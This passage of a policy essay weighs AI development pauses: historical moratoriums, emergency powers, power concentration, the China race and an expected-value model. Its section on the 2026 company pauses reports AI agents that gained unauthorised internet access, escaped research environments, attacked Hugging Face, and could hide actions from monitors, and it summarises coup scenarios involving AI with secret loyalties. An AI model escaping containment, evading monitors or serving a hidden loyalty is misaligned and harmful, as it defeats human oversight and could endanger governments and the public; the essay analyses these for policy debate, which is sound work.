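Someone who wants a three-year pause could support limits on large data centres without supporting restrictions on research, so scientists would remain free to publish. But if nobody yet knew how to make superintelligence safe when the pause ended, she would have to let development resume, extend the controls to smaller computers, or restrict research after all.

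## Whether temporary restrictions on technology come to an end

A three-year pause can't leave a society stagnant for long if it ends after three years, but Matthew Barnett doubts that it would. In 2023 he divided past moratoriums on technology into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans, and he thought an AI pause could easily become a lasting ban too. The table lists most of his examples and adds American controls on encryption.

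| Restriction | Who imposed it | What was to end it | What happened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) | Biologists led by Paul Berg, who asked colleagues worldwide to stop in July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | A conference at Asilomar replaced most of it with safety rules in February 1975, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976 | Months of delay, then more expensive laboratories |
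| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, on flu, SARS and MERS | The US government, which paused funding in October 2014 | A new policy for reviewing such research | Officials adopted a policy and lifted the pause in December 2017 | Scientists had to stop 21 projects, though 10 later won exemptions |
| Exports of strong encryption | The US government, during the Cold War | Nothing in particular | The government loosened the rules in 1996 and dropped most of them in 2000 | Lost sales, and weaker security for foreign users |
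| Nuclear tests | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, informally from 1958 and by treaty from 1963 | A treaty was to replace the informal halt, but the treaty has no end date | The Soviet Union broke the informal halt in 1961. The treaty still bans tests in the air, in space and under water | Harder testing, and no spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions |
| Human cloning | Many governments from the late 1990s, including Britain's in 2001 | Usually nothing, but California's 1997 ban was to expire after five years | The bans remain, and California made its own permanent in 2002 | Probably small, though some bans also stopped research on cells |
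| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | The German government, in March 2011 after the Fukushima accident | A three-month safety review | Parliament voted that June to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023 | About 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, by one estimate |
| New American reactors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 | Each applicant could win a licence by meeting the safety rules | Companies started no plant between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished | Nuclear power supplied about 20 per cent of electricity in 2000, when officials had once expected 56 per cent |

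Most of the lower rows aren't about temporary restrictions, so they are less discouraging than they look. Britain never promised to allow human cloning later, and the countries that signed the test-ban treaty wanted it to last. Only five of the restrictions had a planned end: the biologists' moratorium, the funding pause, the informal halt to nuclear tests, California's cloning ban and the German shutdown. Three of them ended and two became permanent.

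Barnett counts the 1958 halt to nuclear testing, one of those three, as a moratorium that governments later wrote into law, but he leaves out that it collapsed first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. The United States resumed too, and the two countries tested more in 1962 than in any year before. So the 1958 halt is better evidence that a pause can collapse when a rival breaks it than that pauses can't be lifted. A restriction can also return after it is lifted, as happened in May 2025, when President Trump reimposed a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

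Five cases are too few to show how often temporary restrictions end. Even if somebody had picked them at random, the true share that end could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. But the cases come from people making an argument. Barnett wanted to warn against an indefinite pause, while others cite nuclear licensing to show that a society can stop one technology without becoming a police state. Both look for memorable cases, so they would probably leave out a restriction that a ministry dropped after two months.

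### What brought restrictions to an end

An end date alone seems to do little to ensure that a restriction ends. California and Germany both set end dates, but their restrictions became permanent, while Berg's moratorium had no end date and was mostly over in seven months. An end date forces lawmakers to decide whether to continue a restriction, and they can choose to renew it. Since December 2015, for example, the US Congress has used its yearly budget laws to stop drug regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The ban expires with each budget, and Congress has kept renewing it.

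It seems to matter more whether anyone can meet the conditions for lifting the restriction. The biologists at Asilomar matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment rather than demanding proof that recombinant DNA was safe. For some experiments, they required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The government relaxed its guidelines over the following years as evidence accumulated. The condition for lifting the gain-of-function pause was even easier to meet, because officials only had to write a policy.

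A company can sometimes meet a demanding standard of evidence as well. In November 2013 American regulators told the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop selling health reports because it hadn't shown that they were accurate. The company knew what it had to prove, and it supplied evidence for one test, which the regulators authorised in 2015. They approved reports on ten more conditions in 2017.

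California, by contrast, has had a law since 1976 that bars new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent store for the waste from its power stations. A company can't meet this condition by designing a safer reactor, because the condition depends on the federal government. Legislators can still repeal such a law, as Wisconsin's did with a similar one in 2016.

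Passing a test may not end a restriction that people want for other reasons. In May 2011 Germany's reactor safety commission found that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima did, but parliament still voted to close them. An earlier government had decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, and Chancellor Merkel had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The three-month moratorium therefore revived a policy that many Germans already wanted.

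Whether a restriction ends also depends on who gains from keeping or lifting it. Berg and his colleagues wanted to get back to work. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep the encryption controls, but software companies were losing customers to foreign firms and had the money to fight. Few people want to clone themselves, so hardly anyone campaigns to lift the bans on cloning. People blame a nuclear regulator if a reactor melts down, but hardly ever for the smoke from a coal plant that a reactor would have replaced.

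By this standard, an AI pause should be easier to lift than a ban on cloning, because some of the world's richest companies would want it to end, and so would patients waiting for new medicines. Barnett replies that other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, could take over a pause and keep it going. The number of people pushing to end a pause could also shrink over time. When American companies stopped building nuclear reactors, engineers moved to other industries and suppliers closed, which left fewer people to argue for starting again. The same might happen to AI after a ten-year pause, though probably not after a one-year pause.

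### Emergency powers

A government might rush to impose an AI pause after a disaster, using emergency powers. Such powers often last longer than people expect. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has kept the emergency in force. By 2024, more than forty national emergencies were in effect. Most support sanctions against foreigners and do little to restrict life at home, but they show that an expiry date is a weak limit when the person who holds the power can renew it alone.

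Legislatures have a mixed record of letting temporary powers expire. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in March 2020. Northern Ireland's parliament passed a special powers act for one year in 1922, and it lasted until 1973. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired two years later, as planned.

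These examples don't give a rate, and one is hard to calculate because a government and its critics will often disagree about when an emergency ended. Researchers can more easily measure what happens to democracy in the meantime. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in "Autocratization by Decree" (2021), studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Emergency powers may not have caused all of the extra erosion, since a war or an economic collapse can weaken a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Some leaders may also declare one because they already plan to stay in power.

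People pressed hard to end pandemic restrictions because they wanted to see their families and reopen their shops. Most people would hardly notice a limit on training large AI models, so they would have less reason to demand its repeal. A mild pause could therefore last longer than a harsh one, though it would do much less harm to freedom while it lasted.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its AI development after the July attack on Hugging Face. It stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet, and restarted this work piece by piece as each part met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced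 these measures on 18 August, doesn't say when the two-week pause began. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement and restarted on 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI said that the new security work had caused great expense and delays. Its monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches. The company now has a rule for starting small pauses as well as for ending them. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity.

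In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, barred internet access during frontier model training.

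The public learned about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had described other weaknesses the day before, which they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

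Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, though not in response to an incident. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. It also reports that smaller research projects have continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

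*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. That is true, but the post also gives a reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement can get a company into legal trouble.

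These pauses are weak evidence about whether a state would lift its own. OpenAI could restart its training without asking a legislature, and it lost money and perhaps part of its lead each day it waited. Such a company is more likely to resume too early than never to resume. An official who enforces a national pause has nearly the opposite incentives, since he loses no revenue while it lasts and would be blamed for an accident after it ended. The company pauses were also narrow, and they created no agency, inspectors or criminal penalties to abolish later.

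A pause shared by all companies would lie somewhere in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace across companies and countries. OpenAI also argued in November that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). But the fear of falling behind is also one of the main reasons these pauses were so short. If every company stopped at once, none would lose ground to the others by waiting, so they would have less reason to resume quickly.

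### Ending a pause without proof of safety

Barnett's strongest reason to expect an AI pause to last is that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. A system might hide its intentions even from experts who examine it closely. He doubts that companies could provide proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, if the law required it. Like California's rule on nuclear waste, such a law would block development until somebody solved a problem that may have no solution.

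But none of the restrictions in the table ended because somebody proved the technology safe. Biologists resumed their experiments once they had reasonable precautions, and OpenAI resumed training once it had repaired the flaws its agents found. Legislators could write a similar condition for ending a national pause. OpenAI proposes that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. It proposes that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which a company could at least gather evidence about.

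The comparison with biology is limited because an AI model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and bacteria don't. OpenAI's Astra could often tell that it was being tested. A company might therefore pass a test of its monitors and locks while knowing little about what its model would do without them, so a condition for ending a restriction may guarantee less safety if it is easier to meet.

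How long a pause should last therefore depends on how small people want the risk to be. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China, but if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing the race. The pause could then end without proof of safety, though its timing would depend on China's behaviour.

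Barnett also worries that lifting a pause could be dangerous. Chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, so companies could suddenly train far stronger models when it ended. Governments would see this jump coming and might extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump bigger. If methods improve 3-fold a year and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, then after a three-year pause the same budget would buy the equivalent of about 62 times as much computing (3<sup>3</sup> × 2<sup>3/2.5</sup>). If methods improved at half the usual speed during the pause, it would buy the equivalent of about 12 times as much.

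A government could reduce the danger by lifting the pause in steps. A 62-fold increase takes about six doublings, so officials could double the limit on training every three months, and evaluators could examine the new models before each increase. That would take about a year and a half, or somewhat longer because methods would keep improving. The rules on recombinant DNA were also relaxed gradually. However, each step gives somebody a chance to stop the process, and a nervous official could easily leave a partial limit in place permanently.

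Governments can guard against this by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. When an American company applies to test a new drug on people, it may begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects. Amodei's proposed law would similarly make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable AI model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But the agency in charge could extend the wait, so the rule would prevent an endless delay only if the law also limited the extensions or made the agency justify them in court.

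The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger sunset clause in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). A simple majority of legislators could keep emergency powers in force for the first two months or so. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70 and finally 80. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent.

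Ackerman's rule would make an indefinite AI pause very hard to maintain, which Barnett would probably welcome. It would also let a fifth of legislators restart development even if the other four-fifths thought the danger was as great as ever. Ackerman designed the rule for terrorist attacks and expected the need for special powers to fade afterwards. The danger from superintelligence may not fade unless researchers learn something new, so a legislature might prefer to require 60 per cent every year and never raise the threshold. Supporters of the pause would still have to make the case for it every year, and a minority of just over 40 per cent could end it.

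## Whether fast development or restraint concentrates power more

A legislature can end a pause on AI development by refusing to renew it, but only if the officials who enforce the pause obey. In a democracy they usually would, partly because they depend on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who expect them to. Supporters of a slowdown fear that advanced AI would let rulers do without those people, while opponents fear that any authority able to hold AI back would become too strong for anyone to remove. Some policies could lead to both outcomes.

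### Rulers who no longer need anyone's help

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides. Soldiers also desert governments that are already losing, so the effect of defections is probably smaller than this finding suggests.

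Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls people's refusal to take part in wrongdoing an implicit guardrail. Staff turn down unethical tasks or tell the press about them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders. Leaders who replaced these people with machines would no longer face that obstacle.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a coup might then happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could stop them.

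Nobody has attempted such a coup. A complete one would need AI that could replace nearly everyone a ruler depends on, including the mechanics who repair the robots. The AI would also have to follow orders, unlike the OpenAI agents that hacked OpenAI itself. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel observes that successful alignment would produce an army of perfectly obedient workers. So research that makes loss of control less likely could make a coup easier. Patel would like AI systems to have morals of their own, and cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. But a system that may disobey a tyrant may also disobey an elected government, and Patel admits that people will disagree about which refusals are virtuous.

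Fast development could make these coups more likely by turning a small lead into a large one. Suppose AI systems become 10 per cent more capable each month, measured, say, by how much research they can do. A company six months ahead of its rivals has systems about 1.8 times as capable as theirs (1.1<sup>6</sup>). If progress speeds up to 50 per cent a month, a company with the same six-month lead has systems about 11 times as capable. Legislators would also have less time to decide who may command military robots.

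However, a slowdown in training wouldn't stop an army from replacing soldiers with the AI it already had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose other protections, such as audits for secret loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. These measures don't require a slowdown, though they would take time to arrange.

Another idea is to give everybody access to strong AI so that people can defend their own interests. That works poorly if a government or company keeps a far stronger system for itself. To prevent this, new systems would have to reach the public before the leader got too far ahead, and somebody would have to stop the leader from continuing development in secret. A plan to spread power widely might therefore need some of the same limits and inspections as a slowdown.

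### What governments already do with AI

There is better evidence about the AI that governments use today. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts then produced more software, including for private customers, so political control and innovation reinforced each other.

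Using weather helps rule out the possibility that calm places bought more facial recognition. However, the unrest data come from the news, so the study would overstate the effect if reporters missed more protests in heavily watched places. The study is good evidence that AI can help a dictatorship survive. But it covers only one country, which was authoritarian before it bought any of this technology, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

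In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems in both kinds of country from the first idea to current use, including a Chinese policing platform, American number-plate readers and British vans with facial recognition. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to vary greatly between regimes, but found such features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. For example, officials reused administrative records for law enforcement, and users didn't follow the procedures meant to keep a human in charge.

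They also found that dividing a system among many organisations can make abuse harder to stop, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. This counts against the assumption that decentralised technology protects freedom. But six cases can't show how often AI has these effects, especially since the researchers looked only for systems used in surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information.

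Surveillance is also becoming much cheaper. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that America has 100 million security cameras, and that an AI model could process one image from each every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. He says a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year, in which case the cost would fall to about $3 million by 2030. His estimate covers only processing the images. Someone would still have to connect the cameras, many of which belong to shops and households, and send officers when the model flagged something.

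American law allows some of this. Dean Ball told Persuasion that the government usually can't collect private data about Americans without a warrant, but that it can often buy such data from companies, and that analysing it doesn't legally count as surveillance. Pausing the training of stronger models would not change that law or remove existing cameras.

### Giving the state power over AI

Patel was writing about a dispute that began in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel thinks the Pentagon had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, since an army can't depend on a supplier that may switch off its technology. But if the designation stood, companies such as Amazon and Nvidia would have to keep Anthropic's products out of their military work.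 Patel considers this an attempt to destroy a private business for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

He concludes that people who worry about AI safety have been naive to ask for laws that would give the government more of this leverage. A power-hungry leader could stretch a vague term like "catastrophic risk" to cover a company he disliked. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That list is narrower than "catastrophic risk", but an official could still claim that a model that refuses military orders is out of control.

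A law could make such abuse harder by setting the tests in advance and letting a court overturn a refusal. Patel's own example also suggests that not having an AI safety law wouldn't protect companies, because the Pentagon used powers from a 2018 defence law. He would prefer to ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and making bioweapons. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was misusing them. A law about uses would not have required OpenAI to make the test safer.

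Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulators than about restraint between countries, because governments already decide whether companies may sell new drugs and aircraft. His greatest concern is that international restraint could end with one project or one dominant power. Rival countries have no neutral examiner to approve new AI systems. They could pool their secrets and develop AI together, but whoever ran the joint project would control the strongest AI. Alternatively, one country could set the rules for everybody. It would need overwhelming military strength to make a country like China or the United States obey, and it might get that strength from the kind of AI it denied to others.

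In 2024 Amodei described a strategy close to this, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Carlsmith worries about such plans even when the dominant country is a democracy. A few of its officials could end up with sole control of AI that nobody else was allowed to build, a situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think could lead to a coup. A slowdown enforced this way could therefore cause the concentration of power that many of its supporters want to prevent.

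Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work transparent and adding sunset clauses. These measures could expose abuses early, but they would offer less protection once a project had AI far stronger than anyone else's, since its leaders could ignore the overseers. He also points out that restraint might spread power more evenly by giving countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that didn't worry about alignment might join a slowdown to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

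Nobody has run an international regime like this for AI, so these are predictions based on incentives. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. That is mildly reassuring, but AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could be used to monitor a population or do the work of a civil service.

### Companies that slow down together

Restraint could also concentrate power in companies. After Amodei's September proposal, several smaller developers complained to NPR, which discloses that Anthropic helps fund it. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy says an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He works at a research institute that the United Arab Emirates supports, and estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American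 ones. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, warned that small companies shut out of a market must sell to a large company or close.

Whether Bellamy is right depends on what the freeze covers. If everybody had to stop where they were, his institute would stay six months behind. But if it banned only models stronger than today's best, the institute could keep working and might catch up in about six months while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. The leading companies would still have more money and customers.

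There is some evidence that rules can favour large firms even when lawmakers don't intend it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within about a week of the European Union's privacy law taking effect in 2018, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market had become 17 per cent more concentrated. AI licences would work differently, so we can't predict the size of their effect from these figures, but the findings make small companies' fear of licensing more plausible.

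On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, whose subscriptions they expect to lose value. They say the coordination began with a statement that senior employees of several companies signed in July, and that most of it took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded to Amodei's essay.

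The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to be cautious. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everybody if private companies control its safety through self-serving agreements. The plaintiffs therefore accept much of the case for caution.

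Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives can approve of the same essay without making one. If the companies did agree, safety may be a poor legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

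The only later ruling reported so far is procedural and doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the users opposed (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

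If the courts forbid such agreements, companies would need the government's permission to coordinate. This would stop them from running a private cartel, but an official who can grant or withdraw a waiver would gain some of the leverage Patel fears.

Small companies may also lose out if nobody slows down. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that two AI companies would soon control most of the world's computing power. If he is right, fast development could leave small rivals unable to compete, even if there is no agreement to exclude them.

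### Whether democracies would lose ground to China

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing down because they expect China to use the delay to get ahead. Fisher argues that America will give up the race if it only regulates and slows AI. Carlsmith also takes this danger seriously, and says that people concerned about AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian countries, perhaps even to achieve permanent military and economic dominance. Such dominance might lead to lasting tyranny.

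The danger is greatest if America slows down alone. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues guess, and they slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace. China would catch up in a year. If both countries slowed to half speed, China would need a year to make the six months' worth of progress that separates them. So a mutual slowdown could preserve America's lead in capability and double its lead in time.

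This assumes that both countries slow down in proportion. A treaty that banned training above a fixed size would have a different effect, because America could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models than China's. Dylan Patel says that China gets less than 10 per cent of new computing power, though he adds that its companies need less. Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached the limit, and the American lead would shrink.

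American supporters of a slowdown face a conflict in choosing between these rules. A common limit would help small companies catch up with Anthropic, but it would also help China catch up with America. A proportional slowdown would protect both leads, and China would have less reason to sign. America could treat its own small companies more generously than Chinese ones, but that would make an agreement even harder to reach.

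Chinese state media already suspect that the slowdown is a way to keep China behind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the plan, a global framework that excluded China, to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. Trump says the opposite, that China is the only one happy about a slowdown, but he was attacking a slowdown in Silicon Valley, not the global framework.

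A mutual slowdown would protect a lead only if each side could detect cheating, including secret research on better methods. Amodei wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". Susan Rice, the former national security adviser, wants to go further and negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. Cheating on her freeze would have greater consequences, so by Amodei's standard it would need much better verification.

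Carlsmith warns that countries could make such talks fail by assuming the talks will fail. Nobody has tested whether America and China could agree on a slowdown that limited their strongest AI. Estimates of America's lead are also rough, and secret work could make them wrong.

The argument about China also depends on the leading country staying free. Dwarkesh Patel asks why Americans should race to beat a government that forces private companies to serve it if they plan to do the same along the way. An American lead would do little for freedom if a president or chief executive used it to stage the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

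### Five policies compared

The policies in the table differ mostly in how many independent groups could still resist whoever gained power.

| Policy | Who could gain too much power | Who could resist them | What people have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | The company or government that gets furthest ahead | Rivals with similar AI, and soldiers and officials while rulers still need them | Governments using AI for surveillance | Coups that need few human helpers |
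| Voluntary coordination between companies | The leading companies | Courts, customers and companies outside the agreement | Short pauses by single companies, and a lawsuit | A lasting cartel |
| Domestic licensing | Officials who grant licences, and large firms that can afford to apply | Courts, voters and competing firms | Licensing of drugs and aircraft, and political pressure on Anthropic | Officials using AI licences to control critics |
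| A treaty between rivals | The governments that lead it | Each of those governments, by leaving or threatening to leave | Arms treaties that did not produce a world government | How a strict AI treaty would work |
| A single global project | Whoever runs the project | Members of the project, but hardly anyone outside it | Nothing comparable | Almost everything |

A single global project seems the most dangerous for freedom, because people outside it would have no comparable AI to resist it with. A treaty between rivals is less dangerous as long as neither can overpower the other. America and China might still cooperate to hold back smaller countries and companies, and a treaty could become a single project if they pooled their secrets.

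Domestic licensing leaves more people able to object. Several companies can hold licences, and one that loses its licence can challenge the decision in court. That protection is weaker in a country whose judges obey the president, so the same licensing law could be fairly safe in one democracy and dangerous in another. Voluntary coordination creates no new state power, but voters can't remove the people who run it.

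The effect of a policy of no restraint on the concentration of power is harder to predict. If AI improves steadily and rivals stay close behind the leader, fast development could leave power more widely spread than any treaty would. But if AI systems speed up their own improvement, and a six-month lead becomes an elevenfold advantage, one company or government could gain as much power as a single global project would have, without a treaty and perhaps without a vote. Amodei's claim that AI is now helping to build its successors makes this second outcome more plausible, but nobody outside the leading companies can yet measure how quickly the gap would grow.

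## How much risk a better kind of society is worth

Suppose a government has to choose between a policy that is more likely to keep people alive and one that is more likely to keep them free. It could compare them with a simple formula:

*V* = (1 − *e*)[(1 − *t*)*q* + *t*·*w*]

*V* is the expected value of a policy. *e* is the chance that the policy ends in extinction or loss of control, which both have a value of zero, and *t* is the chance of lasting tyranny if people avoid both. A free future is worth *q* and a tyrannical one is worth *w*. *q* includes the value of freedom for its own sake and the value of the years people spend under a temporary policy. Any effect that freedom has on later disasters belongs in *e* or *t*.

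The numbers in this example are illustrative. Fast development has a 20 per cent chance of extinction or loss of control and, if neither happens, a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. Slow development halves the first risk to 10 per cent, but it needs an enforcing authority that might become impossible to remove. How high can slow development's chance of lasting tyranny, *t*, be before the fast path is better?

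| Assumptions | Worth of the fast path | Slow path is better if its *t* is below |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1 and *w* = 0 on both paths | 0.76 | 15.6 per cent |
| *q* = 1 and *w* = −1 on both paths | 0.72 | 10 per cent |
| *w* = 0 on both paths, but *q* = 0.95 on the slow path | 0.76 | 11.1 per cent |

In the first row, lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. The fast path is worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and the slow path is worth 0.9 × (1 − *t*), which is higher until *t* reaches 15.6 per cent. In the second row, tyranny is as bad as freedom is good, so an even chance of either would be no better than extinction. In the last row, people on the slow path stay free but live in a slightly worse society, perhaps because some of the permits never go away.

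If both paths had the same 5 per cent chance of tyranny, the slow path would still be better unless its free future was worth over 11 per cent less than the fast path's. So halving a 20 per cent risk justifies giving up a good deal of a free future's value, but only up to a limit.

The limits depend heavily on *e*, so two people who value freedom equally can still disagree completely about policy. Nora Belrose put the existential risk from misaligned AI at 1 or 2 per cent. If a slowdown cut it from 2 per cent to 1, the chance of tyranny could rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 before the slowdown did more harm than good. She expected a worldwide pause to bring a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny. Someone closer to Yudkowsky and Soares might think that fast development has a 95 per cent chance of ending in extinction and that a pause has a 50 per cent chance. With *w* at 0, that person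 should choose the pause even if it had a 90 per cent chance of ending in tyranny.

Whether a temporary restriction is worthwhile also depends on how much of the future we count. Suppose a pause makes life 20 per cent worse for ten years. Over the forty years an average person has left, that lowers *q* by 5 per cent. Over a thousand years of human history, it lowers *q* by only 0.2 per cent. Much of the literature on delay is about this choice between counting only the people alive now and counting everyone who might ever live.

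### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted all possible future people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each one. On these figures, humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it puts off settling these stars.

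Bostrom took this as a reason to put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

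Since existential risk normally includes lasting tyranny, his argument doesn't support a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises the risk of lasting tyranny by the same amount. But a tyranny that ends counts for almost nothing under his argument, because ten years of the state requiring licences and opening people's letters would be only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future.

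Matthew Barnett objects that the argument needs four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling:

1. Settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
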